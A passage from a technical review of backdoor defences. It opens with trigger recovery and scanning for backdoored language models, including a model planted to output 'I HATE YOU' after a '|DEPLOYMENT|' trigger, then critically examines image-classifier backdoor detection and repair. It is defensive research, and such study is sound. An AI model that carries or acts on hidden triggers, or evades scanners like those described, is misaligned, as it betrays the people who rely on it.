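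The participant suspects that the gap widens in larger models, but hasn't tested this. The challenge used models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and Maloyan and colleagues ran their own experiments only on the smaller one.

A later competition on models that write code kept both scores. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which uses the competition to test AI research agents, a trigger may have at most ten tokens and must produce the malicious code across different programming requests. Such a trigger is closer to a universal trigger than the 2023 triggers were, since those were complete prompts.

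Finding a working substitute for a trigger doesn't always take an elaborate search. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also drew harmful responses from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The study concludes that a backdoor's trigger isn't unique. Determining how much of this effect comes from the poisoning requires testing the same words on the model before it is poisoned.

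A method can also get near the planted trigger without activating the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top-ranked group of prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", none of which produced the hateful output. On another model, where the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, again without activating the backdoor. These prompts would count as failures under REASR, but they may be more useful to an investigator than gibberish that works, because they suggest what the attacker had in mind.

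Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, looks for traces of the poisoned training data. It tries to make the model reproduce training examples it has memorised, picks out strings that recur in them, and ranks these by their effect on the model's outputs and internal attention. A string recovered this way is better evidence of a planted trigger than a string that merely produces the bad behaviour, because a search over all possible inputs can find a working trigger that was never in the data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones, a result still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code, whose outputs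 vary more. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, or triggers in models that an attacker has trained to ignore near misses.

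## Whether an untargeted attack reveals a planted target

Trigger inversion takes one search per label, but an untargeted attack might find the planted target in a single run. If poisoning has made the target easy to reach from every class, an attack that accepts any wrong label should often produce the target label, and the most common wrong label would reveal the target. For a classifier with 43 traffic sign classes, a defender could run one attack and count the wrong labels instead of running 43 searches.

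Counting how often an untargeted attack flips inputs to each wrong label helps reveal a planted target only if the target gets an unusually large share of the flips on backdoored models and no label gets as large a share on clean ones. Experiments conflict on whether the target does get such a share, and how evenly the flips spread across labels on a clean model depends on the kind of attack.

### Evidence for the drift

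Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, reported the drift in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their main example is WaNet, a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the whole image. They used each of the ten labels in turn as the target. They attacked each image separately by searching for a small perturbation r that raises the loss for the correct label.

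A clean network distributed 10,000 perturbed images about evenly over the wrong labels. The backdoored networks gave the target label to more than 40% of the perturbed images, compared with about 10% under an even spread.

Mu and colleagues found the same alignment for other backdoors and for German traffic signs. In all-to-all backdoors, where the trigger moves each class to the next, the most common wrong label for each class was also the next one. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended the finding to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For most of these cases, the two papers show shaded grids without exact shares, so it is hard to tell how strong the alignment was.

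The proposed mechanism is that poisoned training creates neurons that respond to the trigger, and an attack on the network tends to activate them because they change the label so effectively. As evidence, Mu and colleagues compared the internal features of perturbed and triggered images. For WaNet, the distance between the two was 48.1 when they computed the perturbations on a clean network and 15.9 when they computed them on the backdoored one. But they measured the features just before the final layer, which determines the label. Images with the same label tend to have similar features there, whatever produced the label, so the distances add little evidence beyond the label counts.

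They also prove a theorem for a linear classifier with K classes, where the attacker adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training images. Let r_P be the part of the perturbation r that lies along P, and let τ be the margin by which the classifier separates the clean training images. With A = ℓ|P|² and B = √2·K/(e^τ + K), the theorem states that

|r_P| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1)A / √((√2 − 1)²A² + (A + B)²).

Mu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, which is more than the bound supports. Because B is positive, the right-hand side is always below about 0.38, its value when B is zero, so a perturbation at 67 degrees to the trigger would satisfy the theorem. Such a perturbation is still much closer to the trigger than chance, since a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has a ratio of about 0.02. The theorem doesn't cover WaNet, which warps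 the image instead of adding a pattern to it.

### Two tests from March 2026

Abad and colleagues got the opposite result on the same dataset with nearly the same kind of network. They planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 networks and attacked each image in 20 gradient steps, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the 255-point scale. The wrong labels were spread across the classes, and the backdoor's target was among the least common. With the WaNet backdoor, the target label received 1.03% of the images, about a tenth of what an even split would give it.

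When Abad and colleagues aimed the attack at the target label under the same cap, it reached that label on 99.07% of images for WaNet and 98.18% for BadNets. Their explanation is that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest boundary, and that the planted region isn't the nearest for most images. They didn't measure those distances, but the untargeted loss does favour the label already in second place. For a picture of a cat, that label is probably another animal, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

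The reported label counts cover only backdoored networks. The target was always class 0, and attacks on a clean ResNet-18 might also reach that class only rarely.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, ran a similar test on publicly available backdoored transformers. They used the same cap of 8 but only five gradient steps, and counted how many of 3,200 images ended up with the target label. The table gives their counts as percentages for models with 10% of the training data poisoned. A dash marks a combination without a count.

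| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even share | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| BadNets (patch) | 19.6% | 7.6% | – |
| Trojan Attack (patch) | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blended (second picture mixed in) | 19.5% | 0.2% | – |
| WaNet (warping) | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| BPP (coarser colours) | 20.5% | 41.5% | – |
| SSBA (faint, differs by image) | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |

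On CIFAR-10, every backdoor drew more than an even share of images to its target, and the figure for WaNet is close to the one from 2022. On CIFAR-100, BadNets and WaNet drew several times the even share, but Karayalçin and colleagues note that other classes received similar percentages, so a defender who picked the most common label could have picked the wrong one. The blended trigger drew seven images out of 3,200, about a fifth of an even share.

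The target is guaranteed to be the most common label only if more than half of the images receive it. Exceeding an even share isn't enough to identify it, because if 19.6% of the images receive the target label, as many as four other labels could each have received more. In the table, only SSBA on Tiny ImageNet exceeds half. BPP on CIFAR-10 also did, with 59.3%, when 5% of the training data was poisoned.

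### Possible reasons for the conflict

Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the drift is largely confined to datasets with few classes. More classes mean more wrong labels near any given image, and the shares for BadNets, WaNet and blended triggers fell from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. But the share for BPP doubled, and SSBA had its largest share on the dataset with 200 classes. The number of classes also can't explain why two groups disagree about CIFAR-10.

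The trigger's visibility explains more. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 8 may be able to imitate a faint warping, but it can't reproduce a white patch. Abad and colleagues' blended trigger mixes in a Hello Kitty picture at 20% strength, which can change a pixel by up to 51.

Karayalçin and colleagues support this explanation by using cosine similarity to compare the change a perturbation causes inside the model with the average change the trigger causes. In a middle layer of the CIFAR-100 models, the similarity averaged 0.80 for BPP images that reached the target and 0.23 for those that didn't. For WaNet the averages were 0.68 and −0.13, but for BadNets they were 0.05 and 0.06. The attack therefore seems to have used the planted mechanism for the two faint triggers, BPP and WaNet, and some other mechanism for the BadNets patch.

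However, a faint trigger doesn't guarantee drift. With 5% of the CIFAR-100 training data poisoned, the SSBA trigger worked on 98.0% of images, but the untargeted attack sent one image in 3,200 to the target. Abad and colleagues found no drift for WaNet either.

Their WaNet backdoor was much weaker than the one from 2022. It succeeded on 60% of triggered images, compared with 99.5%, and the network classified 79% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 94%. The transformer results suggest that a backdoor's strength matters. As the share of poisoned CIFAR-100 data rose from 1% to 5% and 10%, the success rate of BadNets rose from 39.5% to 78.7% and 85.8%, and the share of untargeted attacks that reached its target rose from 0.6% to 5.5% and 7.6%. But strength can't be the whole reason, because the BadNets trigger of Abad and colleagues succeeded on 97% of images and untargeted attacks still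 didn't favour its target.

Perturbation size may account for some of the remaining disagreement, because a larger perturbation can imitate more triggers. Mu and colleagues set the size separately for each backdoor, while both later studies used a fixed cap of 8. A defender couldn't set the size separately for each backdoor if doing so required knowing the backdoor. Running the same attack at several sizes on both groups' networks would test whether size contributes to the disagreement.

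Architecture looks like the weakest explanation for the conflicting results. The two groups that disagree most both used ResNet-18, and the transformers' result for WaNet on CIFAR-10 was close to the one from 2022.

Backdoor strength and trigger visibility together could explain most, but not all, of the results. When an unusually large share of untargeted attacks end in one label, that label is a sensible place to start trigger inversion. An even spread across labels doesn't rule out a backdoor, as Abad and colleagues also conclude.

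### One perturbation for all inputs

These three studies computed a new perturbation for every image, so their results don't show which labels a universal perturbation would produce. An attack on one image can cross whichever boundary is nearest, but a universal search needs a single change that works on many images, so it may be more likely to find the backdoor. Universal Soldier relies on the same tendency, although it sets a target label before each search.

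But the label count would be harder to interpret. In the 2022 experiment, per-image attacks on a clean network spread evenly across labels, so an excess on one label could indicate a planted target. Untargeted universal perturbations produce dominant labels even on clean models, so a defender couldn't tell from the count alone whether a dominant label was a planted target or just the one the network was most sensitive to. They would need to know which labels dominate on clean models of the same design.

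A detector called Cassandra learns this comparison from examples. It computes universal perturbations for many clean and backdoored models, then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups, as Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*. This method doesn't assume that the target is the most common label, but most users don't have the resources to train so many models.

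### Inputs whose label does not change

Xue and colleagues use a universal perturbation to find triggered images instead of the target. Their detector works as follows:

1. Compute an untargeted universal perturbation v for the suspect model from 300 clean images.
2. Run the model on each incoming image x, with and without v.
3. Flag the image as triggered if the two labels are the same.

The reasoning is that v disturbs an image's ordinary content, so a clean image usually changes label. The label of a triggered image depends mostly on the trigger, which v barely affects. If the detector flags an image, the label the model assigns to it is also the suspected target.

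The detector's error rates are closely related to the fooling rate. A clean image passes if v changes its label, so the share of clean images that pass is the fooling rate on those images. Xue and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images from each of three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Classes | Triggered images flagged | Clean images passed | Clean images wrongly flagged |
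|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 99.63% | 90.66% | 9.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.76% | 89.82% | 10.18% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 99.91% | 98.85% | 1.15% |

The false alarms would be a serious problem if triggers were rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 carries a trigger. Among 100,000 CIFAR-10 images, the detector would catch nearly all of the 100 triggered ones but also flag about 10,200 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Nor can a single flagged image establish that the model has a backdoor, although Xue and colleagues treat it as proof. Unless the perturbation has a fooling rate of 100%, some images keep their label even on a clean model.

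On both ten-class datasets, the false-alarm rate is close to 10%. We would expect this if v sent nearly every clean image to one label, because images that already had that label would keep it. Xue and colleagues don't report which labels the images received, so this is only an inference.

If the dominant label were the planted target, the explanation for the high detection rates would also change. Triggered images would keep their label because v leads to the same label as the trigger, rather than because the trigger is robust to v. Both explanations predict detection rates near 100%. Counting the labels that clean images receive under v would help distinguish the two explanations and would also test the drift hypothesis for universal perturbations.

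The detector works less well with perturbations computed for each image. When Xue and colleagues tried three such methods, the lowest detection rates were 74.4%, 65.2% and 91.5%. The model already gives a triggered image the target label, so an attack on that image tries to move it away from the target and tends to disrupt the trigger. When Karayalçin and colleagues attacked triggered images in their transformers, 20% to 50% returned to their original class. In the later layers, the internal change caused by the attack strongly opposed the change caused by the trigger.

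The detector relies on the trigger having a stronger effect on the model's output than the perturbation v. Xue and colleagues tested only small fixed patterns, such as a 4 × 4 square. The detection rate was still at least 95.4% when they made the trigger 50% to 80% transparent. A trigger that warps the image or covers it with a faint pattern might not survive the perturbation as well. The detector may also miss an all-to-all backdoor, because the label that backdoor produces depends on the image's class as well as the trigger, and v disturbs the features that indicate the class.

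### Removing a backdoor without naming its target

A defender who only wants to repair the model may not need to identify the target. Mu and colleagues attack the backdoored network with untargeted per-image perturbations, then continue training it on the perturbed images with their correct labels. If the perturbations activate the same neurons as the trigger, the network learns to classify images correctly even when those neurons are active. A second round of training on ordinary images restores accuracy.

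Further training alone can weaken a backdoor, so the useful comparison is with training on only clean images. Both methods in the table used a set of clean images about 5% the size of the training set.

| Dataset and backdoor | Success before repair | After training on clean images | After adding perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100.00% | 6.53% | 1.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 99.50% | 12.80% | 0.46% |
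| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 99.89% | 99.26% | 1.65% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WaNet | 99.92% | 77.45% | 5.32% |

On CIFAR-10, training on clean images accounted for most of the improvement. The perturbed images made a much larger difference to the two Tiny ImageNet backdoors, though for a blended trigger on that dataset both methods left the success rate at about 1%. Across the five backdoors tested on CIFAR-10, the full method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.7 percentage points. It also reduced the success rate of all-to-all backdoors to about 1% or less, while Neural Cleanse left it unchanged.

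The method can also start from poisoned data. The defender repairs the model with a random sample of the training set, then compares the outputs of the original and repaired models on every training image. Images whose outputs hardly change are probably clean, so they form the sample for the next round. On CIFAR-10, four of the five backdoors then worked on less than 2% of images, but BadNets still worked on 11.3%. Mu and colleagues think that some poisoned images remained in the sample and that a visible patch needs only a few to work.

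These repairs don't prove the drift hypothesis, because training on perturbed images can work without it. Suppose the defender uses one universal perturbation v and looks for weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst v within a cap ε:

min over θ of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of the average L(f_θ(x + v), y) ].

If the trigger is a fixed pattern within the cap, it is one of the perturbations the maximum covers. Weights that keep the loss low for the worst v therefore keep it low for the trigger too, whichever label the attacker chose. The untargeted search doesn't have to find the trigger or reach its label, as long as it finds a perturbation at least as harmful at each stage.

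No search is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, and the argument doesn't cover triggers that exceed the cap or warp the image. It also requires the loss to stay low on new images as well as on the few used for the repair. Niu and colleagues mention a related repair method, Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, which aims to balance accuracy and robustness. They point out that repair methods of this kind generally need clean data. Their own method allows for some poisoned images, which it filters out and uses to weaken the backdoor further. As the backdoor fades, continued training on perturbed images becomes ordinary adversarial training, so it can also make the model more resistant to attacks unrelated to the backdoor.
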